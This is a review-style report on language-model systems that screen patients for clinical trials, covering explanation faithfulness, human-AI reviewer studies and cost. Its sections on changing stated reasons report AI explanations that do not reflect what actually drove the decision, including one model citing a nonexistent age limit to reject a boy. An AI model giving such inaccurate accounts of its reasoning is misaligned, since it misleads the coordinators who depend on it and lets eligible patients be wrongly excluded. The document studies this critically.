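Two thirds of GPT-4's wrong decisions had a correct explanation. A decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the benchmark, but the two experts who labelled the benchmark often disagreed with each other (their kappa was 0.54). Wornow and colleagues conclude that either some labels were mistaken or clinicians can reasonably differ. An explanation can also describe the record accurately but reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a model could correctly quote the sentence about Anna's desk and her dog and still classify her as too ill for the trial.

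A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the decision is right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong, and its explanations are incorrect at the rates the clinicians found. A reviewer who questioned only the decisions with an incorrect explanation would catch 20 of the 80 mistakes and also question about 28 correct decisions.

The clinicians most often complained that GPT-4 used outdated medications and laboratory values when several notes mentioned them, the same error as relying on Anna's 2021 biopsy. Requiring an explanation also made GPT-4's decisions slightly less accurate. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these ratings are mainly of historical interest.

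Jin and colleagues obtained similar ratings for TrialGPT. The physicians considered 87.8% of its explanations correct, 9.7% partially correct and 2.6% incorrect. Most of the incorrect ones concerned criteria that TrialGPT had labelled "not included" or "not excluded", where it usually had to infer something that the patient description did not state. Jin and colleagues call the explanations "faithful", but the physicians checked them against the patient description and did not test whether the explanations had determined TrialGPT's labels.

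Such ratings remain uncommon. Ghosh and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that measurement of how informative these explanations are ranges "from limited to non-existent". TrialGPT 2.0 lists supporting evidence, possible incompatibilities and missing information separately, and users in Fang and colleagues' small survey rated its clarity 4.38 out of 5 on average. A clear explanation is easier to check, but the score doesn't measure whether the reasons were true.

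### Changing the stated reason

An explanation that satisfies a clinician is plausible, but it may still be unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) attributes this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. Nobody can tell from an explanation's text alone which considerations produced the model's answer, so researchers change something and see whether the answer changes too. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* does this by deleting text from a clinical case, and concludes that a model's accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with other models are all misleading signs of faithfulness. Even if ten runs all reject Anna for the same reason, that reason may not be what led to the rejection.

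Another method is to delete part of the model's reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had commercial models answer 100 medical exam questions step by step, then removed one reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removal improved answers about as often as it harmed them. This test probably understates how much the reasoning matters as a whole, because if either of two steps is enough to reach the answer, removing just one won't change it.

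*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) gets around this problem by corrupting the reasoning, and the typical model's accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers also edited the questions in clinically meaningful ways. Across 14 models, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they re-examined. The unchanged reasoning is more worrying, because it did not reflect the new evidence.

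Exam questions differ from trial screening, where a stated reason refers to a particular criterion and a particular fact. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the September 2026 paper on VERDICT, tests trial-matching systems directly, in five steps:

1. Take a patient whom the system rejected and list the reasons it gave.
2. Have a language model edit the record so that those reasons no longer apply, with as few other changes as possible.
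3. Have another model check that the edit makes clinical sense, removes the stated reasons and adds no new obstacle. Discard edits that fail.
4. Run the same system on the edited record.
5. Count whether it now accepts the patient.

Suppose a system rejects Anna and gives a missing performance status score as the reason. An evaluator can test this explanation by adding a score of 1 to her record and running the system again. If the system still rejects her, the missing score was not the full reason.

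The researchers applied the test to several systems that leave the decision to a language model. In the table, "criterion by criterion" is a prompt that makes the model assess every criterion before it decides, and "direct verdict" is a prompt that asks for one overall decision with a short explanation. The researchers ran Wornow and colleagues' system, which they call ZSPM, with a modified prompt.

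| System | Valid tests | Rejection reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion by criterion, GPT-4.1 | 866 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 599 | 61.1% |
| Criterion by criterion, GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% |
| Direct verdict, also asked what would have to change, GPT-4.1 | 807 | 57.7% |
| Direct verdict, GPT-4.1 | 464 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 417 | 26.6% |

Even the best of these systems upheld more than a third of its rejections when its stated reasons no longer applied. Asking the model what would change its decision raised the share of rejections reversed by only about nine percentage points.

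A rejection may stand because the patient also failed another criterion that the explanation left out. The explanation would then be incomplete, but the model would not necessarily have made up its reason. Either way, a coordinator may obtain the missing fact and still be unable to settle the case.

The percentages depend on how the researchers made the edits. When GPT-4.1 made and checked the edits instead of GPT-5, the five systems running on GPT-4.1 reversed only 16.7% to 56.0% of their rejections. A clinician audited a sample of the GPT-5 edits, including edits for VERDICT, and considered 93 of 118 (79%) valid. The procedure also has no control group of irrelevant edits to show how often they change a verdict.

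### How VERDICT reaches a decision

In VERDICT, the language model reads the documents but does not make the decision. It first translates the protocol into small conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". It then looks for each condition in the patient's record and marks the value as either observed, with the supporting passage, or supplied by the missing-information policy. If neither source gives a value, the condition stays unresolved.

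A solver makes the decision. This is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. If *φ* stands for the trial's requirements and *S* for the patient's observed and policy-supplied values, the patient is eligible when

*φ* ∧ *S*

can be true, where ∧ means "and". An unresolved condition may take whatever value helps, so missing information that the policy doesn't cover counts in the patient's favour.

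Anna's trial would become

*φ* = (HER2-positive) ∧ (performance status ≤ 1) ∧ (days since radiotherapy ≥ 28) ∧ (creatinine ≤ 1.5) ∧ (days since creatinine test ≤ 14).

Suppose the language model takes her HER2 status from the 2021 biopsy and leaves her performance status unresolved. Then *S* contains HER2-negative, 42 days since radiotherapy, creatinine of 0.9 and 7 days since the test. The requirements and these facts cannot all be true, so the solver returns "ineligible".

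A second computation finds the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. For an ineligible patient, it keeps the trial's requirements fixed and looks for the fewest patient facts that would have to change to meet them. For Anna, changing HER2 to positive is enough, and the paper calls this a pivotal condition. For an eligible patient, the computation looks for the smallest change that would make the patient fail. Finally, the language model puts the result into ordinary prose, under instructions not to change the verdict.

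Anna's explanation would be that she is ineligible because her tumour is HER2-negative, and that she would qualify if it were positive. That reason did determine the decision, and it shows the coordinator which fact to check. But the decision is wrong because of an error in translating her record, and VERDICT's guarantee covers only the translated record.

### A published case

One of the paper's examples is a 10-year-old boy who snores, has pauses in his breathing at night and is very sleepy in class. The trial is for people with obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Patients must have symptoms such as snoring and sleepiness, and a stable medical history with no change in medicines that could affect sleepiness. The seven exclusion criteria include other sleep disorders, sedating psychiatric drugs in the past three months and pregnancy. The reference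 label is "eligible".

VERDICT matched the symptoms to "nighttime snoring" and "excessive sleepiness during class" in the boy's chart, and ruled out pregnancy because he is male. It found no reason to exclude him, so it accepted him. Its explanation ends with a list of facts to confirm at the first visit, such as his current medicines and any hearing or visual impairment.

The direct-verdict system used the same model, GPT-4.1, and rejected him. The decisive reason it gave was that he was 10 and the trial "does not specify inclusion of pediatric patients", but the criteria contain no age limit. His age was correct and easy to find in the chart, so checking only his age against the chart would have missed the problem. The explanation also counted the pregnancy criterion against him because pregnancy did not apply.

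VERDICT's explanation is also flawed because it marks the stable medical history criterion as met, although the chart contains no information about the patient's medical history or medicines. It later lists changes in medication among the facts to confirm. The "met" value may have come from the missing-information policy, but then the explanation should have labelled it as an assumption.

In a second example, VERDICT accepted a 65-year-old man for a trial on blood clots in the lungs after confirming little more than his age and sex. It listed 12 items still to check, including whether a scan had confirmed the clot. ZSPM rejected him partly because the chart mentioned no such scan. The reference label is also "eligible", but here that means only that nothing in a very short chart rules him out, so a coordinator would have to check nearly everything else.

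### VERDICT's results

On the 363 synthetic pairs from the TREC 2021 collection, VERDICT running on GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.83. The best system that used only a language model scored 0.78, and another system that also used a solver scored 0.70. A solver is therefore not enough to make a system accurate, and much also depends on the translation and how the system treats missing information.

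Once VERDICT identifies the conditions and their values correctly, the solver applies the missing-information policy the same way every time, while the prompted systems followed it in at most 81% of cases.

The policy can be consistent and still be wrong. Of the 59 errors described earlier, 31 came from missing information and 10 from misread criteria. Another 14 arose because the benchmark's labels were looser than strict eligibility, three involved criteria that nobody could settle from a chart, and one involved a trial description with its inclusion criteria missing. A better solver would not have prevented any of these errors.

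Another language model, given lenient instructions, audited the translations and rated 328 of 348 criteria (94.3%) fully correct. The audit counted incomplete number ranges separately, and these appeared in at least four of the 40 trials. In one example, "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18", so VERDICT could accept a 70-year-old even though every step of its logic was valid.

The researchers gave VERDICT the same five-step test. They edited the written record and had VERDICT translate it again, because changing only the facts in the translated record would have reversed every rejection by definition. VERDICT reversed 84.3% of its rejections in 388 valid tests, a higher rate than any of the other systems.

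This lead is uncertain. Only 67% of the edits made for VERDICT passed the automatic check, and the clinician judged 7 of the 15 audited ones valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. After the researchers adjusted for invalid edits, VERDICT's rate was 80.9% (95% confidence interval 56% to 95%), and the best of the other systems had 72.7% (65% to 82%). VERDICT's interval overlaps those of all the other systems except ZSPM. The test also covered only rejections, so it doesn't show whether the reasons for accepting patients are faithful.

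Clinicians compared explanations in two samples of 16 patient-trial pairs each. They found VERDICT's explanation more useful than ZSPM's in 13 pairs and equally useful in three. In the comparison with the direct-verdict system, they preferred VERDICT's explanation in 11 pairs and the other system's in three, with two ties. The system names were hidden, but the reviewers were co-authors of the paper, and the explanations differed so much in format that they could have guessed which system produced each one.

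The researchers chose the pairs so that VERDICT's verdict disagreed with the reference label in half of them. The labels are imperfect because they are the majority vote of five differently worded GPT-5 prompts. VERDICT's explanation won in 13 of the 16 pairs where its verdict disagreed with the label, and in 11 of the 16 where it agreed. In this small sample, there is no sign that the preferred explanation belonged to the correct decision. The researchers warn that a reviewer may trust a formal-looking derivation and check the extracted facts less carefully.

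## Do source-linked explanations help human reviewers?

In a randomised trial of cancer prescreening, research coordinators were about five percentage points more accurate with an AI's annotations than without them, but no faster. The separate effect of seeing the source passages is unknown, because reviewers in this and similar studies saw the AI's answer and its evidence together.

### The randomised trial

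Ravi Parikh and colleagues compared chart review by a coordinator alone, an AI alone, and a coordinator with the AI's annotations. The trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2024) reproduces, lists 355 charts from community oncology practices. All the patients had colorectal cancer or non-small-cell lung cancer.

*Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an abstract on the first 74 charts, describes the method. Two coordinators read the charts in blocks of 20, and each coordinator was randomly assigned to see each block with or without the annotations. For each chart they filled in 13 items, such as cancer stage, earlier drug treatment and biomarkers. The AI combined machine learning with explicit rules and was not a general language model of the kind hospitals now use.

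Two or three clinicians who did not know how each chart had been reviewed set the correct answers. A chart's accuracy was the share of its items that matched those answers exactly. The trial therefore measured how well coordinators collected facts, not how often they judged eligibility correctly.

Parikh, in *Ravi B. Parikh*, a post that the news site OncoDaily reprinted, gives the main results:

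| Measure | Coordinator alone | Coordinator with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all items | 71% | 76% |
| Accuracy, biomarkers | 81% | 91% |
| Accuracy, tumour staging | Lower | Higher |
| Accuracy, performance status | Higher | Lower |
| Time per chart | About 37 minutes | About 37 minutes |

If the final analysis used the same 13 items, a gain of five percentage points means about two more correct items for every three charts. Coordinators using the AI still got about three items wrong per chart. Some of these would be differences of judgement, since the two coordinators agreed on only 86% of items before the trial.

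The AI alone was less accurate than the coordinators alone (63.5% against 76.7% in the first 74 charts), but it could still help because its mistakes were distributed differently. With AI assistance, biomarker errors fell by about half. Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* also reports gains on all three parts of a cancer's stage (tumour size, lymph nodes and spread to other organs). Biomarkers and stage usually appear in a pathology or scan report, so a coordinator can confirm them once the AI has found the right page. A wrong performance status score is harder to refute because records often contain no score to check it against.

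In the first 74 charts, the median review took 34.1 minutes with the AI and 43.9 without it, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Parikh thinks that staff spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work, and that the checking may protect against over-reliance. The trial did not test that explanation.

With 355 charts, the overall gain is unlikely to be due to which charts happened to be chosen. But only two coordinators took part, and other people may respond to an AI differently. Mendel.ai, the company whose database supplied the charts, funded the study. Winship Cancer Institute states that the company had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation.

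### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Parikh reports that staff did worse with the AI than without it when it was badly wrong. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong answer that people would have avoided on their own. Parikh also reports that staff did worse than the AI alone when it was right but they doubted it, and calls this confirmation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the more general terms over-reliance, for accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice.

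The same habits can cause both failures. If a reviewer never abandons a correct answer that the AI shares, then

accuracy with AI = *b* + *a* × *m* + *h* × *r*,

where *b* is the share of items that both would get right, *m* the share that only the AI would get right, and *h* the share that only the human would get right. The reviewer adopts the AI's correct answer in a proportion *a* of the cases in *m*, and keeps the correct answer in a proportion *r* of the cases in *h*.

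Suppose that a coordinator is right 80% of the time unaided, adopts half of the AI's useful corrections and resists 70% of its harmful ones. If the two make mistakes independently, the result depends on how good the AI is at each criterion:

| Criterion | AI alone | Coordinator alone | Coordinator with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is weak | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| AI is strong | 90% | 80% | 87% |

The coordinator uses the AI in the same way for both criteria, and so relies on it too much for one and too little for the other. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, would improve one result and worsen the other. Telling coordinators how accurate the AI has been on each criterion would be more useful.

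Automation bias can be severe. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

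The effect was smaller in a test with written cases, which are closer to chart review. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents read case descriptions with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Residents chose the right management for 84.0% of cases when the estimate was sound and 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy also fell, mostly among residents early in their training.

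*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but on average its help did not improve their performance because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and its uncertain recommendations made performance worse. That is a concern for triage, because the coordinator receives the cases the AI was uncertain about. Hiding the AI's provisional verdict on those cases, while still showing the relevant passages, might avoid some of the harm.

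### The TrialGPT 2.0 experiment

Fang and colleagues also used their 900 pairs, from 100 cancer patients and nine trials, to test how clinicians perform with TrialGPT 2.0. Two clinicians each reviewed every pair. One had the AI's help for the first 50 patients and worked alone on the other 50, while the second did the reverse. This counterbalanced design gives every patient one assisted and one unassisted review, and keeps a difference in the clinicians' overall skill from being mistaken for an effect of the AI.

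The clinicians sorted each pair into three groups, which the researchers matched to TrialGPT 2.0's categories:

| Result | Clinician with AI | Clinician alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference standard | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| "Low Fit" pairs labelled "Highly Recommended" | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| "Highly Recommended" pairs labelled "Low Fit" | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Other disagreements | 49 | 36 | 88 |
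| Mean decision time per patient | 58.4 seconds | 129.8 seconds | Not applicable |

The AI changed the kinds of mistakes the clinicians made but did not improve their overall accuracy. With it, they almost stopped recommending clearly unsuitable trials but made more of the milder errors involving the middle category. The number of suitable trials they dismissed as "Low Fit" rose from two to four. Those counts are too small to show a difference, but they are no evidence that the AI helped clinicians avoid false exclusions, the more serious mistake in prescreening.

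The reference standard came partly from the two clinicians it was used to score. Each pair had labels from the assisted reviewer, the unassisted reviewer and an independent clinician who had not seen the AI's output. If all three agreed, their label became the reference, so both reviewers were counted as right. A fourth clinician decided the rest. This raises both reviewers' scores and makes TrialGPT 2.0 look worse beside them, since it contributed no label. The comparison between assisted and unassisted review is fairer because each reviewer contributed one label.

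The timing covers only the decisions on the nine trials, which took about 14 seconds per trial without the AI and six and a half with it. It leaves out the time clinicians spent reading about the patient and the time TrialGPT 2.0 took to produce its report. The patient notes averaged 325 words. If reading one took 90 seconds with or without the AI, the total time would fall from about 220 seconds to 148, a saving of 33% instead of the reported 55%. With a full hospital record, the reading could take far longer than the decisions.

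The time saved may also have differed between the two clinicians. The published averages imply that one took 158.8 seconds per patient alone and 41.2 with the AI, a reduction of 74%, while the other went from 100.9 to 75.5, a reduction of 25%. However, each clinician saw different patients with and without the AI, and one half of the patients may have been harder to screen.

The notes were so short that a link to the exact passage would have added little to TrialGPT 2.0's written reasons. The experiment therefore tests the value of an AI's assessment more than the value of source links.

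### Correcting answers that come with sources

A study of inflammatory bowel disease comes closer to how a coordinator would use source links. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) had two residents, a fellow and a medical student fill in a research database from patients' charts. The typical chart contained 279 notes. Each participant reviewed ten patients by hand and, for another ten, corrected values that a language model had already extracted. Clicking a value opened the full note with the relevant passage highlighted.

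With the AI, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% (142 of 207 values) to 89% (185 of 207). The AI saved the most time on facts that take some searching. Finding the date of diagnosis took a median of 65 seconds by hand and 13 with the AI, while there was no significant difference for smoking history. Accuracy also improved most on facts scattered over several notes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people working by hand stop searching once they find a plausible value.

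These gains are larger than those in Parikh's trial, but the evidence is weaker. A single clinician set the reference answers, and the paper is inconsistent about how often they matched the answers that independent reviewers agreed on. One passage gives 81% and another gives 100%.

The participants may also have added little to the AI's own accuracy. The model averaged 69.3% in a separate test on 12 variables, counting three as zero because it never found a value for them. It averaged 92% on the other nine. The 92% can't be compared directly with the participants' 89% because the two tests covered different sets of variables, but most of the improvement could have come from participants accepting AI answers that were already right.

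Neuse and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation of the interface, which is that participants saw nothing to correct when the model missed a value. The source links led only to things the model had found. The accuracy comparison also excluded variables that were systematically missing or had fewer than four entries, which may have hidden some of these omissions. In trial screening, an exclusion criterion can depend on a single sentence, and if the AI misses that sentence, a reviewer who sees only the AI's findings has no reason to look for it.

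Source references do not always save time. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the record for some patients, and also an AI summary with references to the source notes for others. They took 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 without it, and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with it and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

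When the physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, and those who used it more finished faster. The effect on time also varied between physicians, which is a reason for caution about studies with only two reviewers. Seven of the eight physicians believed the summaries would save them time, though the measured difference was less than a minute. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and one suggestion was to show them when the reader hovered over a statement.

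The time a reviewer saves probably depends on how much of the record they stop reading. Parikh's coordinators seem to have kept checking the record and saved no time, while participants in the bowel disease study worked from extracted values and saved more than half their time. Rosenthal and colleagues report 43-second reviews for MSK-MATCH, which is too little time to reread a record of about 121 documents. Fast review therefore depends on the AI having found every relevant passage.

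### An experiment that would isolate the source

All these studies compare reviewers who have no AI with reviewers who have both an AI answer and some evidence or reasoning. If accuracy improves, reviewers may have copied the AI's correct answers. The source may also have helped them catch the AI's mistakes, or made them more willing to accept those mistakes. We can't separate these effects using average accuracy alone.

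Separating them requires at least three groups, with chance deciding which reviewer sees which patient in which form:

| Group | What the reviewer sees for Anna's HER2 status |
|---|---|
| No AI | The record |
| Answer only | The record and "HER2-negative: not eligible" |
| Answer with source | The record, the same answer and a link to the 2021 biopsy report |

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the answer, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the source. All reviewers need access to the whole record, because those without a link could not check anything otherwise. A fourth group that saw the source passage without an answer would show how much of the benefit comes from faster searching.

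Researchers should report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, source links that lead reviewers to accept every answer would raise average accuracy, but reviewers would no longer catch the AI's errors.

Wrong answers are rare in a good system, which makes such a study large. Suppose that reviewers accept 40% of wrong answers without a source and 25% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

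7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

wrong answers. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that means nearly 3,000 cases per group. At 37 minutes per chart, one group alone would take about 1,800 hours. The number would be higher still if each reviewer judged many cases, since one person's decisions tend to resemble one another.

Researchers can reduce the work of testing explanations by planting errors, but reviewers who meet many obvious mistakes become more suspicious than they would be in a hospital. A sensible compromise would be to mix a modest share of real errors from an earlier run of the system with correct answers. For a triage workflow, the cases should also be ones the system would send to a person, since reviewers may treat a mixed batch of easy and difficult charts differently.

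### Experiments that come close

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used this kind of design outside medicine. People answered questions with a language model's help, and the researchers separately varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

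*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar result for written reasoning. Tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring using the AI's label, either alone or with highlighted relevant text, written reasoning, or both. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect. Both experiments suggest that it is safer to show people the evidence than to give them an argument for the AI's answer, though neither involved patients or trained medical staff.

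The closest experiment with clinicians suggests that the sources themselves can be a danger. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease on their own. For each question, they then saw the answer of an AI called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

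The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by always accepting its answer.

Their response to CORA depended strongly on whether the citations seemed to support it:

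| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These citations may have been about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The finding fits Zhang and colleagues' concern that readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof.

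The experiment does not show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and every physician saw CORA's answer before judging the citations. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have been more likely both to call a citation supportive and to switch answers. No group saw the answer without citations, and a second look at a question may improve accuracy even without AI. With 23 cases, the true share who kept the right answer could be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

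Chanda and colleagues propose a follow-up that would pair right and wrong answers with citations that support the answer, citations that only match its topic, citations that contradict it, or no citation. A version for trial screening would also need citations to genuine passages that a later document has replaced, as with Anna's 2021 biopsy report.

The two sets of results are compatible if source links help mainly when the source exposes the mistake. If the AI said that Anna's radiotherapy had ended last week, the coordinator could follow a link to the letter and see that it ended on 4 May. If the AI called her HER2-negative, a link to the 2021 biopsy would seem to confirm the error, and might make the coordinator less likely to look for the April report. Source links should therefore help reviewers more when the AI misreads a document than when it fails to find one.

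Software that flags what an AI has left out might help with missing documents. *CARE* (2026) describes a small experiment in which three clinicians checked AI-written medical summaries against the source text, with and without flags on possible omissions. For all three, a larger share of omissions was counted as caught with the flags, partly because the scoring included any omission the software flagged, even if the clinician did not mark it. But all three also marked more genuine omissions themselves when they had the flags.

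## How much review time and money does the workflow save?

MSK-MATCH cut the time staff needed to review an unclear case from 20 minutes to 43 seconds, and the average cost was $0.96 per patient-trial pair. It also closed 61.9% of cases without review. Together, these figures imply that the system could save more than 90% of staff time, even if people audit some of the closed cases. Other systems have saved less, and published costs usually leave out the work of preparing each trial and maintaining the system.

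### What a reviewer can do in 43 seconds

MSK-MATCH filled in the eligibility form with its own explanations before a reviewer opened an unclear case. In their abstract, Rosenthal and colleagues do not describe how they timed the reviews or whether staff handled the same cases with and without MSK-MATCH, so the 20 minutes may be an estimate. Syed and colleagues also give about 20 minutes for a manual review in San Antonio, a figure that came from asking coordinators. Even if a manual review took only 10 minutes, 43 seconds would still be 93% less.

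It is also unclear whether the $0.96 covers only the language model or includes the reviewer's time. At an assumed staff cost of $40 an hour, 43 seconds of work costs $0.48, so a reviewed case would cost either $0.96 or $1.44 in total. Twenty minutes at the same rate costs $13.33.

Two other studies indicate how much a reviewer can do in 43 seconds. In Kern's test of TrialTriage, the five human reviewers took an average of 9.8 minutes to classify 30 cases of two or three sentences each, or about 20 seconds per case. In the bowel disease study, participants with source links needed a median of 13 seconds to determine a patient's date of diagnosis. A reviewer with 43 seconds can therefore read a short explanation and open one or two linked passages. That is enough if only one or two criteria are in doubt, but it leaves no time to search the record for something the AI missed.

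### The workload for 100 cases

The published figures give these totals for 100 patient-trial pairs:

| Workflow | Staff time |
|---|---|
| A person reviews all 100 cases at 20 minutes each | 33.3 hours |
| A person reviews 38.1 cases at 20 minutes each | 12.7 hours |
| A person reviews 38.1 cases at 43 seconds each | 27 minutes |
| The same, plus an audit of 10% of the automatic cases at 20 minutes each | 2.5 hours |

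Reviewing fewer cases saves 20.6 hours, and reviewing them faster saves another 12.2. The second saving is less certain because review in Parikh's trial took as long with the AI as without it. If that happened at a hospital, its reviews would still take 12.7 hours. If the AI cut review time by 55%, as Fang and colleagues reported for TrialGPT 2.0, they would take 5.7 hours.

The first saving may be too high because it is based on 20 minutes of manual review for each clear case. A coordinator can often stop at the first failed criterion, for example when a patient is over the age limit. If the 61.9 clear cases took eight minutes each, full manual review would take 21 hours, and closing those cases automatically would save 8.3 hours instead of 20.6.

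The savings from triage also depend on what a hospital compares it with. If a person reviewed all 100 cases with the AI's explanations, at 43 seconds each, the work would take 72 minutes. Closing 61.9 of them automatically would save only 44 minutes. If assisted review really is this fast, a hospital could reasonably have someone look at every case. But such a quick look might not catch many errors, because reviewers readily accept a wrong answer that seems to have a source.

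The audit accounts for about two of the 2.5 hours. It is slow because the auditor has to read the chart without relying on the AI's explanation. If the hospital audited 10% of automatic cases, it would have to process about 2,100 pairs before it had audited the 130 charts needed to confirm an error rate of no more than 2.3%. It could audit a larger share when a trial opens and a smaller share later.

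### Smaller savings in other studies

MSK-MATCH cut the time per reviewed case by 96%, an unusually large reduction. Morrison and colleagues cite a 42.6% reduction in clinicians' screening time for the original TrialGPT. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise, but Challenges Remain in Improving Inefficient Clinical Trial Screening* (2025) reports that manual screening often takes more than 40 minutes per patient and that an earlier automated system cut screening time by 34%.

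The review article *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a prospective evaluation with 3,804 cancer patients, in which median screening time fell from about 120 minutes to about 30. The 30 minutes include automated processing and clinical review, so they do not show how much work was left for staff. Massive Bio (2026), the company behind the system, announced that it matched patients "four times faster than conventional methods". Even if the comparison is sound, much less time can be saved where screening initially takes 20 minutes rather than 120.

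The time saving reported in San Antonio is a projection. Syed and colleagues estimate that their system needs about four hours of human set-up, however many patients it screens, while manual review takes 20 minutes per patient, or nearly 50 hours for their 149 patients. The four hours do not include checking the system's suggestions. Fully reviewing the 12 patients it flagged, at 20 minutes each, would add another four hours. The total of eight hours is still 84% less than manual review, but it assumes that nobody checks the 137 patients the system rejected, two of whom were eligible.

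### What language models have cost

The fee for running a model depends mainly on how much text it processes. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the models are now obsolete:

| Design | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| RECTIFIER's task with GPT-4, before retrieval and other economies | $15.88 per patient |
| RECTIFIER, one question at a time | $0.11 per patient |
| RECTIFIER, questions combined | $0.02 per patient |
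| GPT-3.5 at UT Southwestern | $0.02 to $0.03 per patient |
| GPT-4 at UT Southwestern | $0.15 to $0.27 per patient |
| GPT-4 in the OncoLLM study | $6.18 per patient-trial pair |
| OncoLLM, a smaller model with extra training | $0.17 per patient-trial pair |
| MSK-MATCH | $0.96 per patient-trial pair |

HealthDay News reported RECTIFIER's two lower cost figures when the study came out in June 2024. Retrieval lowers the cost by shortening the text, and combining the questions lowers it further because the model doesn't have to process passages again for every criterion. The highest and lowest figures in the table come from the same study and model, so design affected cost far more than the choice between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

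Training a smaller model adds a fixed cost, which Morrison and colleagues report was $2,688 for OncoLLM. At a saving of $6.01 per pair over GPT-4, the savings cover this after about 450 pairs. A hospital that could run GPT-4 for a few cents, as with RECTIFIER, would never recover the training cost, although it might still want a local model for privacy.

The UT Southwestern study shows why the fee alone is a poor measure of value. Beattie, Owens and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 criteria from a head and neck cancer trial in Dallas in *Large Language Model Augmented Clinical Trial Screening*. They developed their prompts on 20 patients and tested them on another 54, of whom 25 had enrolled. GPT-4 took 7.9 to 12.4 minutes per patient and GPT-3.5 took 1.4 to 3, but these figures measure computing time, not staff time.

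GPT-4's median accuracy across prompts was 84% on individual criteria. When Beattie and colleagues required a patient to meet every criterion, however, its median sensitivity was only 16%, according to AJMC's report on the later journal version. That corresponds to identifying four of the 25 enrolled patients. A hospital that relied on these verdicts would have saved a lot of staff time but missed most eligible patients. Beattie and colleagues suggest flagging patients who meet a large enough share of the criteria and having a person review them, which brings back some of the manual work.

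Paying for GPT-4 to process more text would probably not have solved the problem. In 95% of the 21 errors the researchers examined, it had found the relevant text but misinterpreted a detail such as a date, a location or a clinical requirement.

### Prices in 2026

More recent models can process whole records, and the cost of doing so is easy to estimate. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, measured the complete notes of 1,000 randomly chosen patients at Stanford. There were 435,797 notes. The published figures imply an average of about 466,000 tokens per patient, tokens being the words and pieces of words by which model providers charge. At the list prices of 21 September 2026, processing each record once would cost:

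| Model | Price per million tokens | Whole record | After removing repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.35 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $0.93 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $2.33 | $1.23 |
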